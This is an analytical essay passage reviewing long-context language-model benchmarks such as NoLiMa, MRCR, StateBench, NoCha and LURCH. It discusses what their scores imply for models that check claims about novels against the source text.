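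At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models tested on NoLiMa, all from 2024, scored less than half their short-input scores. GPT-4o, the best of the 12, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 64,000 tokens on RULER but only 2,000 on NoLiMa, even though NoLiMa's threshold for that model was slightly lower.

The researchers then put the shared words back. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B directly about the opera house, it got 98.5% right at 32,000 tokens, compared with 56.2% on the one-step questions and 25.9% on the two-step ones. Giving it four names to choose from, one of them correct, raised those two scores to 93.1% and 87.2%. So the model could usually make the connection once it had a word to search for.

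Adding one irrelevant sentence that contained the question's key word cut GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. Written reasoning helped somewhat, but the score of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, still fell from 99.9% to 31.1% on the ten hardest questions.

This matters to a critic because summaries paraphrase. The scene behind "Nora turns down the post in Lisbon because her father is ill" might contain a doctor's bag in the hall and a letter she tears up, but not the words "ill" or "because". Claims usually name a character, but the name is less useful than in NoLiMa's easier, multiple-choice setting, where the right name occurred only in the needle. Nora's name is on almost every page of the novel, so it doesn't help to find the scene.

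### Telling near misses apart

MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, tests whether a model can pick the right passage out of several that fit the same description. Google introduced it with Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI later released an open version. Mai and Attia describe the open version in *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford University leaderboard. The model gets a long artificial conversation in which a user requests one short text after another, including several poems about tapirs. It must then reproduce, say, the second tapir poem, preceded by a given code.

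An answer without the code scores zero. Otherwise the score depends on how closely the answer matches the right poem, so a model that reproduces the wrong poem may get some credit for phrases the two poems share. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model chose the right poem 60% of the time.

A critic needs this ability to check any claim about an event that happens more than once, such as the arrival of one of Nora's three letters.

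Yen and colleagues tested the same open models on plain lookup tasks and on the version of MRCR with four matching requests. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, Google's Gemma 4 31B went from 100% to 99.1% on lookup, and Kimi Linear went from 99.2% to 98.4%. On MRCR, Gemma fell from 91.1% to 62.8% and Kimi Linear from 94.3% to 81.5%, and needle scores alone would not have shown most of this difference.

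Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, studied near misses more directly. In their main task, the model gets about 26,000 random strings of letters (roughly 128,000 tokens) and must find five neighboring strings in alphabetical order. They then planted eight near misses of the same length, each with one pair of strings out of order. The table gives the scores at high reasoning effort.

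| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sorted run | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| The same, with near misses scattered through the text | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| The same, with near misses clustered around the right answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The models could tell a near miss from the right answer when the candidates were close together, but failed when they first had to find the candidates in different parts of the text. When a model was wrong, even the first string of its answer was wrong, which suggests that it had failed to find the right run rather than copying it badly.

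The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about reading. The models could write at most 16,000 tokens, including their reasoning, and most failures came from hitting that limit. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 92% on the basic task instead of 62%. The collapse also didn't occur with lists of words from real documents, where scattered near misses lowered Opus from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4 at 36%. Still, the number of candidates clearly matters. When Jain and Velingker shortened the strings to fit about 60,000 into the same number of tokens, GPT-5.4 dropped from 92% to 10%, even with the larger limit. A source's length in tokens therefore only partly indicates how hard it is to check. It is easier to find "the trial" in a 130,000-token novel with one trial than in a file of court records of the same length.

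### Following links

In GraphWalks, which OpenAI published in 2025, the model gets a long list of connections between points in a network. Some questions require it to list every point directly connected to a given one. Others require a breadth-first search, which means starting at one point, finding its neighbors, then their neighbors, and so on for a set number of steps. Jain and Velingker point out that reading the list once from top to bottom isn't enough for this search, because a connection near the start may become relevant only after the model has read one near the end.

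Checking a claim about how a secret spread through a family is similar. To confirm that the housekeeper told the doctor about the letter and the doctor told the sister, a critic has to find both conversations and connect them, and the novel may present them out of order.

Researchers disagree about what GraphWalks measures. *Trace as State* (2026), a paper on reusing a model's written reasoning, describes the task as maintaining a picture of the network across a long list. Yen and colleagues consider it another recall test because the text states every connection. In their results, Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 75.1% at 8,000 tokens to 42.7% at 128,000, while Qwen3.5-35B scored 78.3% at both lengths, so scores don't always decline with length.

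### Keeping track of changes

Some facts change during a text, and the critic has to know what is true at the moment the claim is about. Researchers call this state tracking. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026), which introduces a test of state tracking from the research institute Ai2, gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary the knife just before a murder.

The paper behind the test, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), sorts such problems into four levels of difficulty:

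1. A value never changes once the text has set it, like a character's birthplace.
2. A new value replaces the old one outright. Alice is in the basement, and later she enters the canteen.
3. The new value depends on the old one. A debt grows by five pounds, then by another three.
4. The new value depends on something else that may also have changed. Taylor moves to wherever Bob is at that moment, or two people swap places.

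At the second level, the model only has to find the latest statement about Alice. At the third and fourth levels, a single missed step can make the final answer wrong. The researchers calculated the share of steps at which changing a value could affect the final result. The median was 8% at the first two levels and about 75% at the third and fourth.

Swaps are especially hard because their order matters. If A, B and C hold 1, 2 and 3, swapping A with B and then B with C gives 2, 3, 1, but swapping B with C first gives 3, 1, 2. Additions to a debt can be made in any order, so only their total matters.

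A script wrote all of StateBench's texts by filling in templates. The researchers used AI tools to help write the script, but no AI model wrote the texts. Every problem comes in six versions, including computer code, spreadsheet cells, colored lights and people moving between rooms. None of the texts is a story. Even the version about people is a list of sentences like "Alice enters the basement", with up to 64,000 changes.

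Four commercial models took the test: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All did well at the first two levels. At the third and fourth, they did no better than guessing once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, well within their context windows.

The paper also gives mathematical reasons to expect models to struggle. Which levels a model can solve at any length depends partly on how precisely it stores numbers. With a fixed number of digits, standard attention can solve the first level. With somewhat more precision, it can also solve only part of the second. An idealized form of attention, whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, can solve exactly the first three levels, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity.

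These limits apply to a model that answers in one pass. A reasoning model can write down the state after every change, but it writes more as the number of changes grows.

Yen and colleagues saw the downside of this in a test based on the cup game. Each of 100 tables holds five cups with three balls under them, the text describes a series of swaps, and the model has to say where the balls on one table ended up. Many of the open models they studied worked through the swaps one at a time until they ran out of tokens. Doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens didn't help, although a larger limit did help GPT-5.4 on the alphabetical task.

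At 512,000 tokens, leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often did no better than a simple guess on the cup game, a similar game with piles of coins, and a simulated market. Each task had only 50 questions, and the models ran at medium reasoning effort with instructions not to rely on code. A short program could solve the cup game exactly, but nobody can write one for a novel, because novelists don't describe each change in the same form of words.

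These failures matter less than they seem to for most claims about a novel. Checking who has the knife at the end usually means finding the last time it changed hands, which is a second-level problem, and novels rarely contain thousands of exchanges. Sources that resemble ledgers are riskier. Checking a claim against a set of share transfers, a stock list or a contract with twelve amendments can be a third- or fourth-level problem, especially when one amendment changes a clause "as previously amended".

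### Noticing what is missing

AbsenceBench (2025) reverses the needle test by giving the model a document and a copy with some lines deleted, then asking it to name the missing lines. The documents include poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. In a needle test, the model looks for tokens that match the question, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy for attention to match. The model has to check that each line of the original still has a counterpart in the copy.

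A critic does the same when it checks whether a summary left out something important. Catching an invented event, such as the duel, is the reverse task. AbsenceBench pairs nearly identical texts, whereas a 20-claim summary is far shorter than a 130,000-token novel and does not match it line by line.

One experiment by Jain and Velingker resembles the critic's problem. The model had to find a run of five neighboring strings that each contained certain letters. In one version it had to return any such run, and in the other it had to return all of them. Each text contained exactly one, so both versions had the same right answer. But a model that has to return every run can't stop at the first one, because it has to rule out others in the rest of the text.

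Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% when it could return any one run and 59% when it had to return all of them. At low reasoning effort, the same change lowered its score from 91% to 20%. GPT-5.4 lost only two or three points. Opus 4.6's score rose from 87% to 99%, but only because it had refused to answer some of the easier questions. Having to rule things out therefore lowers some models' scores much more than others'. A critic also has to rule things out whenever it reports that the source never mentions something.

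### Scores near a million tokens

Developers often report long-context results in a system card, the document they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Agentpedia, a third-party website, quotes the GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model. These are F1 scores, which drop when the model misses correct items or includes wrong ones.

| GraphWalks task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
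|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 68.1 | 79.4 |

Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on the simpler questions, which covered only direct connections. So it could find the relevant lines in a text of that length almost perfectly, but it lost accuracy when it had to use one finding to look for the next. A critic would have to search in this way to check how the secret reached the sister, but not to check what the housekeeper said.

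When it launched Claude Fable 5 the same month, Anthropic also wrote that the model stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks. In one example, the card game Slay the Spire, letting the model keep notes in files improved its play three times as much as it had for Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence about how well the model can check claims against a novel. A model in a long task chooses what to write down as it goes and can skip whatever it doesn't need, but a critic can't know in advance which detail of the novel the next claim will depend on.

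Developers' scores are hard to compare because each developer chooses which tests to report. When Mai and Attia set up their leaderboard, Amazon had published no long-context results for its Nova Premier model, and for Nova Pro it had published results on the original needle test and one other. Their leaderboard tests every model on the same five tasks, including MRCR and two from RULER. But it uses inputs of only up to 128,000 tokens, even though the ten models had context windows of between 300,000 and 10 million tokens.

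Independent tests also lag behind new releases. Neither StateBench nor the tests by Yen and colleagues included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Since Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 11 points on the longest searches, scores even a few months old may well understate what the newest models can do.

A needle test in which models check claims would be more useful to a rater, and the consultancy AIMultiple offers one, VELC-Bench. It has only 100 items, so a score near 90% has a margin of error of about six points. Claude Fable 5 also searched the file with tools instead of reading it. That may be a sensible way to check a claim, but the model's score then measures search and is weak evidence of how well it reads a long text in its context window.

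### What a high score supports

In a standard needle test, the prompt indicates that the text contains the answer. RULER's retrieval prompts state that the text contains special magic numbers and that questions about them will follow. Hsieh and colleagues also supplied the opening words of each answer to stop models from refusing or adding explanations. The score therefore measures how often a model finds a fact when the text states it.

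A critic doesn't know whether the fact it is looking for is in the book. Suppose it finds 99% of the facts stated in a novel. If the summary says Nora is twenty-three and the novel says nineteen, the critic will very probably find the right sentence, and the rater can look it up. If the summary says she fights a duel, the 99% figure doesn't measure how often the critic would accept some other quarrel as the duel or report a real duel as an invention.

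So a high score on a needle test is evidence only that the model can find a fact the source states. Checking claims requires that ability and others that the test doesn't measure. A critic checking a global claim, like the one about Nora's trust in her sister, could find every relevant scene and still misjudge what the scenes show together.

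## Claims about whole novels written by their readers

Karpinska and colleagues tested whether models accept false statements about a book, which a needle test can't measure. Their test, NoCha (short for "novel challenge"), gives a model a whole novel and one sentence about it, and the model has to say whether the sentence is true or false.

NoCha has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Each pair has a true claim and a false one with nearly the same wording. Sixty-three of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, and the other four are classics such as *Little Women*. The 67 books average about 127,000 tokens, close to the length of Nora's novel, and the longest has 336,000.

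### Writing claims that are hard to check

Twenty-three people, most of them freelancers, wrote the claims about books they had already read, which kept the cost down. Reading an average book takes at least eight to ten hours, but someone who has already read it can write six to ten pairs of claims in an hour. The standard fee was $45 for 15 pairs.

The instructions required true claims to be indisputably true. False claims had to be indisputably false as a whole but partly true, and writers could not just swap in a random name. In the example they received, Martha marries an art broker before she becomes involved with Patrick. The false claim says she marries the broker despite her romance with Patrick. A model that checks only that the wedding and the romance happened will accept this claim, because the error is in their order.

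Karpinska and colleagues chose recent books because models have almost certainly seen the classics in training. To get around this problem, some earlier tests first asked the questions without the book, but a model that fails without the book may still partly remember it, and that memory may help once it has the text. Others changed the characters' names, but models still recognized the books. A novel published in May 2024 is unlikely to be in the training data of a model released that same month.

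Readers wrote the claims because a model that can't reliably check claims about a novel can't reliably write them either. In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write claims from the full text of novels and checked 52 by hand. About one in nine was invalid, and the model's explanations for a further 29% cited the wrong chapters.

To measure human accuracy, the NoCha team gave 76 pairs about six books to other readers of the same books, with the same instructions as the models. These readers agreed with the original labels on 148 of 152 claims, or 97.4%. In one of the two disputed pairs, the second reader got the length of an engagement wrong, a detail the novel mentions once. In the other, the original writer had confused *The Great Gatsby* with a film of it. A rater who hadn't read the book could not come near this accuracy.

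### One pair, step by step

NoCha's website gives an example from *The Tainted Cup*, a mystery novel of about 162,000 tokens. In the true claim, a character called Nusis can't work out what type of portal a key from Rona's wooden chest opens, despite her skills as an "Apoth". In the false claim, she uses her skills and succeeds.

According to the reader who wrote the pair, the supposed key is actually the cure for a kind of poisoning, which is why Nusis makes no progress with it. To check the claim, a model has to connect the object in the chest with her failed attempt and with what the object really is. Searching for "key" and "portal" would turn up passages that treat it as a key.

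One of the models rejected the true claim, saying that the key had not come from Rona's chest. Given the false claim in a separate prompt, it correctly rejected that too, and this time it did not dispute that the key came from the chest. Someone who saw only the second answer would think the model had understood the story, but its two answers gave opposite accounts of the same fact.

### What pair accuracy measures

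This is why a model gets no credit for labeling only one claim in a pair correctly. If it ignores the book and answers "true" with probability p, its expected pair accuracy is

p × (1 − p)

This is the usual 25% for guessing when p is a half, and 16% when p is 0.8. A model that always gives the same answer gets half the individual claims right but no pairs. *LongNovel* (2026), a newer test in which models look for errors in summaries of novels, instead uses balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two kinds of label and gives such a model 50%.

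A model can therefore score below 25% on pairs without doing worse than guessing on single claims. Command R, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), labeled 56% of the claims correctly, slightly better than guessing. But it gave both claims in a pair the same label 73% of the time, so its pair accuracy was only 19.6%.

GPT-4o had no such preference overall. It labeled 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly. If its successes on the two kinds were independent, it would get both claims right in 58.8% of pairs (0.775 × 0.759). It did so in 55.8%, or 344 of 617. The published counts imply that in 258 of the other 273 pairs, it gave the same answer to two contradictory claims, calling both true in 134 pairs and both false in 124. It labeled both claims incorrectly in the remaining 15.

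Pair accuracy shows more clearly than single-claim accuracy whether a model has found the detail that matters. But a critic's user sees it judge one claim at a time, so GPT-4o's 76.7% accuracy on single claims is the more natural figure for that use. That is still poor, because if its mistakes were independent, a critic with that accuracy would judge all 20 claims in a summary correctly in only about one of every 200 summaries.

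### How the models of 2024 did

Karpinska and colleagues tested six commercial and five open-weight models in the first half of 2024, all of which are now obsolete. The table covers the commercial models, and its last two columns again come from the published counts.

| Model | Pairs tested | True claims right | False claims right | Pair accuracy | Called both true | Called both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
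| GPT-4o | 617 | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% | 33% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 514 | 59.7% | 83.7% | 48.1% | 12% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% | 14% | 42% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 617 | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% | 17% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 515 | 51.7% | 78.1% | 34.2% | 17% | 44% |

Two of these models with similar scores would have made very different critics. At these rates, on the earlier summary with 17 true claims and three false ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would catch two or three of the false claims but also flag seven or eight of the true ones. Claude 3 Opus would catch two of the false claims and flag about three true ones. Both would probably do better on a real summary, because most of its claims would be easier than those in NoCha, but they would still tend to make different kinds of errors. The same company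 released both models within a few months of each other, so knowing the developer doesn't help predict which kind of error its next model will tend to make.

The open-weight models all scored below 25%, from 22.5% for Command R with a simplified prompt down to 3.9% for Gemma-10M. Three of the five had only two to four billion parameters, and some of their failures had little to do with reading. For example, Gemma-10M often produced computer code that contained neither "true" nor "false".

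On NoCha, the open-weight models of early 2024 scored at or below chance on the test as a whole. The commercial models did better. Even on the claims that needed the whole book, they taken together got 41.6% of pairs right, well above the 25% expected by chance, although very far below the readers. The summary people sometimes give of NoCha, that models were near chance on claims about whole books, is therefore correct only for the open-weight models.

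### Does it matter how much of the book a claim needs?

That figure comes from a subset in which four annotators recorded how much of the book the evidence for each pair spanned. The commercial models together got 59.8% right when a sentence or two was enough, 47.6% when the claim needed a longer passage, and 41.6% when the evidence was scattered through the book.

The apparent steady decline rests on 121 pairs from eight books, and only 15 of those pairs could be settled by one or two sentences. In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between pairs and between annotators, global claims were significantly harder than sentence-level ones (p = 0.03), but the difference between global and passage-level claims was not significant (p = 0.96). The subset therefore supports the view that claims are easier when one or two sentences settle them. It gives no real evidence that claims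 are harder when they depend on the whole novel rather than a single scene.

Individual models also varied a lot. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 12 of 13 sentence-level pairs right and 10 of 23 global ones. GPT-4-Turbo got 46% of sentence-level pairs right, 45% of global ones and 26% of passage-level ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 6 of 23, was the only commercial model close to chance on global claims.

The sentence-level result may be the most surprising of the three, because the models failed on four in ten pairs even though these claims are the closest NoCha comes to a needle test. Unlike a planted needle, a sentence in a novel about how long two people were engaged looks like every other sentence in the chapter.

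### The same models on RULER

Five of the models also have published scores on RULER at 128,000 tokens. For the open-weight models, the NoCha column gives the better result from two prompts.

| Model | RULER | NoCha pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Command R | 76.0% | 22.5% |
| Command R+ | 63.1% | 17.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.3% | 14.5% |

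The comparison is a warning about synthetic tests, as Karpinska and colleagues say. Command R found 98% of the needles in the basic test at this length but was little better than chance at judging claims. Still, both tests put the five models in the same order. RULER seems to have predicted reasonably well which of two models would read a novel better, though it was no help in predicting whether either would read it well enough.

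The two columns also use different scales. A model that guesses scores near zero on most of RULER and 25% on NoCha, so the size of the gap between the columns is hard to interpret. The GPT-4-Turbo scores also come from different versions of the model.

### Taking the rest of the book away

In NoCha, the commercial models didn't do worse on longer novels, though they should have if length is what makes novels hard. The correlation between a book's length and a model's accuracy on it ranged from −0.13 to 0.05, and none of the six values was statistically significant. Among the open-weight models, Command R and Phi-3-mini did worse on longer books, at least with one of the two prompts.

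Comparing books is a weak test of the effect of length because the claims also differ, and a long fantasy novel may attract harder or easier ones. Four of the books allowed a better test because they are collections of stories or essays. For 69 pairs, the researchers knew which story the claims were about and could give the model either that story alone or the entire collection. The stories average about 8,500 tokens, and the collections range from about 81,000 to 129,000.

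The table compares each model's score when given only the story with its score when given the full collection, on the same pairs. The number of pairs varies because one collection was too long for the GPT-4 models and the Gemini models refused some of the texts.

| Model | Pairs | Story alone | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 69 | 63.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 51 | 54.9% | 39.2% |
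| GPT-4o | 51 | 70.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43 | 55.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44 | 40.9% | 40.9% |

This is the clearest evidence in NoCha that irrelevant text hurts performance, because the claim and its evidence stay the same and only the surrounding stories are added or removed. Claude 3 Opus lost 26 points over all 69 pairs, and the paper puts its largest loss at 44.5 points. The two Gemini models, which had windows of a million tokens, lost almost nothing, so even in 2024 such losses were not an unavoidable effect of length.

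Claude 3 Opus lost accuracy mostly on false claims. When given the whole collection, it recognized 75% of the true claims, down from 80%, while its accuracy on false claims fell from 81% to 62%. A critic with this pattern would miss more errors, which the rater can't see, and raise hardly any more false alarms.

The story's position in the collection may also have mattered. Claude 3 Opus lost about 35 points on stories in the first and middle thirds, but nothing on those in the last third. That would fit the advantage of recent text in the position experiments. However, only 16 of the pairs were about stories in the last third, GPT-4o lost points in all three thirds, and Karpinska and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from such small numbers.

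Even when given only one short story (the middle column of the table), the best model failed on three pairs in ten. Much of the difficulty must lie in working out what a story implies, and cutting the source down to the right few pages would not remove it. For weaker models, length made the difference between doing the task and failing at it. Command R+ scored 12% with the whole collection and 47% with the story alone.

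### Invented worlds

The commercial models together got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which covers fantasy, ghost stories and anything else with unrealistic elements. All six models did worst on speculative fiction.

One explanation is that a model can use general knowledge to fill gaps in its reading. That knowledge covers roughly how a New York publisher or a Victorian household works, but information about what an Apoth does has to come entirely from the book. Length could also contribute, since the speculative novels average 148,000 tokens and the contemporary ones 115,000. But the models did best on the historical novels, which average 133,000.

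The high score for historical fiction is less informative than it looks because the group has only 67 pairs and includes classics that the models had probably seen in training. GPT-4o got 11 of its 15 pairs about *The Great Gatsby* right. The difference between contemporary and speculative fiction is more reliable, since it rests on hundreds of pairs and is statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a model's scores on ordinary novels would overstate how well it checks documents with their own rules and vocabulary, such as a company's internal procedures.

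### Right labels with wrong reasons

A critic has to say what is wrong with a claim, and NoCha prompted the model to write an explanation of up to a paragraph before its answer. Three of the researchers checked these explanations for seven books they had read, but only for claims the model had labeled correctly.

| Model | Wrong explanations for correct labels |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.9% (13 of 77) |
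| GPT-4o | 21.7% (15 of 69) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.3% (13 of 46) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45.0% (27 of 60) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.9% (27 of 41) |

Some of the mistakes would have misled a rater badly. One false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* misidentifies Owen as Trey's cousin, when he is the heroine's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly labeled the claim false, but its explanation repeated this error and wrongly objected that Owen isn't really trying to solve the mystery. A rater who followed this explanation would delete a correct statement and keep the error.

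GPT-4o made up evidence for another correct label. The claim was about who helped a woman called Grace get rid of a body, and the model quoted a line, which isn't in the book, where the man grabs her by the neck. A text search would quickly expose that invention, but a genuine quotation that proves nothing is harder to catch. GPT-4o supported a claim about early hints of a murder by citing a bloody handprint from the prologue, but the narrator is only listing things that mystery prologues usually contain, and the victim in that book dies of poison.

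Responses with quotations weren't generally more accurate. About half of Claude 3 Opus's responses contained quotation marks, whether the label was correct or incorrect. Every quotation the researchers looked up was in the book.

The explanations may also have had little to do with the answers. Claude 3 Opus stated its verdict in the first sentence of 68% of its explanations, despite being told to explain first. In a pilot with 176 pairs, it scored 39.8% whether it explained before answering, explained afterwards or didn't explain at all. GPT-4o's scores in the three conditions were within two points of each other. Apparently, a short paragraph of reasoning was too little to help with a book, or came too late to affect the answer.

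### Objections

Readers can disagree about a novel, and some of the models' "errors" might be defensible readings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim that described a ghost as benevolent, because the book never calls her that. The reader who wrote the claim concedes that the text doesn't state it directly, but points out that the ghost plays music to cheer up the heroine and protects her from an evil spirit. The model's answer is pedantic but not absurd, especially since the prompt required it to answer "false" if any part of the statement was false. This strictness may account for some of the 398 pairs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet called both claims false. A test that showed the model both claims and asked which was true would not have penalized it for being strict.

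Strictness can't explain most of the failures, though. Other readers given the same instructions agreed with 97% of the labels, and a lenient model, Claude 3 Opus, failed about as often by accepting false claims. Many of the errors are also misreadings. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected a claim about who fathered a child on the grounds that the book leaves the question open, but late in the book the father tells his granddaughter who he is. And a critic that rejects everything the source leaves implicit is unhelpful to its rater, even if each rejection is defensible.

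Another criticism is that the models did not all attempt the same pairs. Google's service refused about 49% of the claims with a "prohibited content" error, and the GPT-4 models could not take books longer than 128,000 tokens. Only 354 pairs have labels from all six commercial models. GPT-4o still came first on these, with 58.2% correct, close to its overall score, but its lead over Claude 3 Opus was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The refusals therefore make the exact ranking uncertain but do not change the overall findings much.

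NoCha also covers only English books, nearly all of them fiction. Novelists deliberately mislead readers, for example by using narrators who lie or by withholding the fact that explains a scene until 300 pages later. Annual reports aren't written this way, so a model may check claims about them more reliably than claims about novels. That may not hold for a file of witness statements, where many people lie and no author eventually reveals the truth. Karpinska and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to other texts.

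Outsiders can't check the scores. The team keeps most of the data private, partly for copyright reasons and partly so that developers can't train on it. This protects the test from the contamination that spoiled older ones, but everyone must rely on one university group to run new models. Others have only a small public sample about old books. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports pair accuracies of up to 55.6% on it. That is almost the same as GPT-4o's score, but the two are hardly comparable. The paper's scores move in steps of one sixty-third, which matches the 63 pairs about the four classics, and its models read retrieved excerpts and a summary rather than the books.

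### Scores since then

According to NoCha's leaderboard page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team added 164 claim pairs about 13 more books in November 2024. It then tested models on the new claims if they had scored above chance on the old ones. When several models from one family qualified, the team tested only the latest version.

Pham and colleagues report that by February 2025 OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview led with 67.4%, almost 12 points above GPT-4o's original score but still about 30 points below the readers' score. Small open-weight models had also improved. The best reached 32.4%, slightly above chance, after extra training on claims that other models had written.

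There appears to be no public NoCha score for a model from 2026. The 67.4% score is from a model that is now more than two years old, and the figures in the original paper are older, so neither is an estimate of what a current critic can do.

Results on other tests suggest that current models would do much better. On Fiction.LiveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, OpenAI's o3 scored 100% at 128,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. Both models have since had several successors. Kimi K3 ranks first with 88.7% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a 2026 test of reasoning about documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Neither test uses matched pairs of true and false claims, so their scores can't be converted to pair accuracy, and a model could do very well on both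 and still lean towards calling claims true.

A rater can find out in an afternoon whether a particular critic leans toward calling claims true or false. Writing 15 pairs about a recent book the rater knows well takes about two hours. The rater then gives the critic each claim separately, along with the full text. Fifteen pairs are enough to reveal a critic that calls nearly everything true, but far too few for an accurate score, since the margin of error could be as much as 25 points either way.

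## Questions whose evidence is scattered through real documents

NoCha's annotators labeled only 121 pairs of claims by how much of the book was needed to check them, too few to show whether scattered evidence is harder for models to use than evidence from a single scene. Settling that takes thousands of questions about real documents and an exact measure of how scattered the evidence is.

Goldman and colleagues distinguished scope from dispersion in 2024 but chose not to quantify either, and they describe their chart of existing tests as subjective. They placed book summarization among the most demanding tasks on both measures, but the datasets for it contained texts of at most 20,000 tokens.

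### Putting numbers on scope and dispersion

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turned both ideas into formulas. Take a document of L tokens, of which S are evidence, and let H be the number of tokens from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then

scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Scope is the share of the document that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.

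Nora's novel has 130,000 tokens. Suppose the description of the man mending the boat takes up 200 tokens near the start, and the passage naming the trial witness takes up 200 near the end. Suppose also that the stretch from the start of the first passage to the end of the second is 120,000 tokens long. Scope is then 400/130,000, or 0.3%, and dispersion is 119,600/129,600, or 92%. The table compares this claim with two others, using invented lengths.

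| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora turns down the post in Lisbon because her father is ill | One scene of 1,300 tokens | 1% | 0% |
| The man who mends the boat is the witness at the trial | Two passages of 200 tokens, in a stretch of 120,000 | 0.3% | 92% |
| Nora's trust in her sister wears away | Forty moments of 150 tokens, in a stretch of 126,000 | 4.6% | 97% |

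The dispersion formula uses only the two outermost pieces of evidence, so it gives nearly the same value to two passages at opposite ends of a book as to forty passages spread throughout it. It also fails for claims of absence. Confirming one requires the whole text as evidence, so S equals L and the formula divides zero by zero.

Qin and colleagues added a third measure, reasoning depth, which is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the result of the previous one. In their example, the question of which film came out first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*, has a depth of two. Looking up the two release years counts as one level because neither lookup depends on the other, and comparing the years is the second.

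### Small effects across 6,550 questions

Qin and colleagues' test, LURCH, has 6,550 English questions from 17 existing datasets, about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They started with 323,040 questions and, among other filters, dropped any that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the document. Where a dataset didn't mark the evidence, they had a model find it, and kept the question only if another model could answer it three times out of three from that evidence alone. This filter removes questions that are hard even when the model is given the right passage, and NoCha's short-story experiment suggests there are many of them.

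Answering most of the questions requires very little text. The median scope is 0.66%, or roughly 700 tokens in a document of typical length. Three datasets, on company reports, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, supply 71% of the questions. LURCH is therefore better evidence about claims like the one about the boat than about global claims like the one about Nora's trust.

GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open-weight Qwen models answered every question three times and averaged about 85%. The researchers estimated how the score changes when one property goes from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its dataset while the others stay the same.

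| Property | Change in score, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Document length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

These effects are real but modest. A drop of two points means one more wrong answer in every 50 questions. The order of the four is less certain than it looks in the table, because eight of the datasets have the same 25th and 75th percentiles of depth. Those datasets count as zero. In the other nine, depth has the largest effect at −3.02 points, ahead of scope at −2.72.

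Length did more harm when the evidence was spread out. Scores were 1.13 points lower on longer documents than on shorter ones when dispersion was low, and 2.01 points lower when it was high. The drop was 0.75 points for narrow scope and 1.64 for broad scope. Qin and colleagues call the decline on dispersed evidence sharp, which seems too strong for two points, but its direction matches the bottleneck argument's prediction.

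Difficulties also add up. The models scored 5.4 points below their dataset average on 164 questions that were above the median in scope, dispersion and depth, but extreme in none of them. Many global claims about a novel would be high on all three.

Some results don't fit the overall pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher when scope was broader, and the interval around that figure excludes zero. The three new properties also add little to a forecast of which questions a model will get wrong. Adding them to a forecast that already used the dataset, the model and the document's length reduced its error by only 0.58%, while using the dataset alone reduced the error by 4.5%. The kind of question and the kind of document evidently matter more than how far apart the evidence lies.

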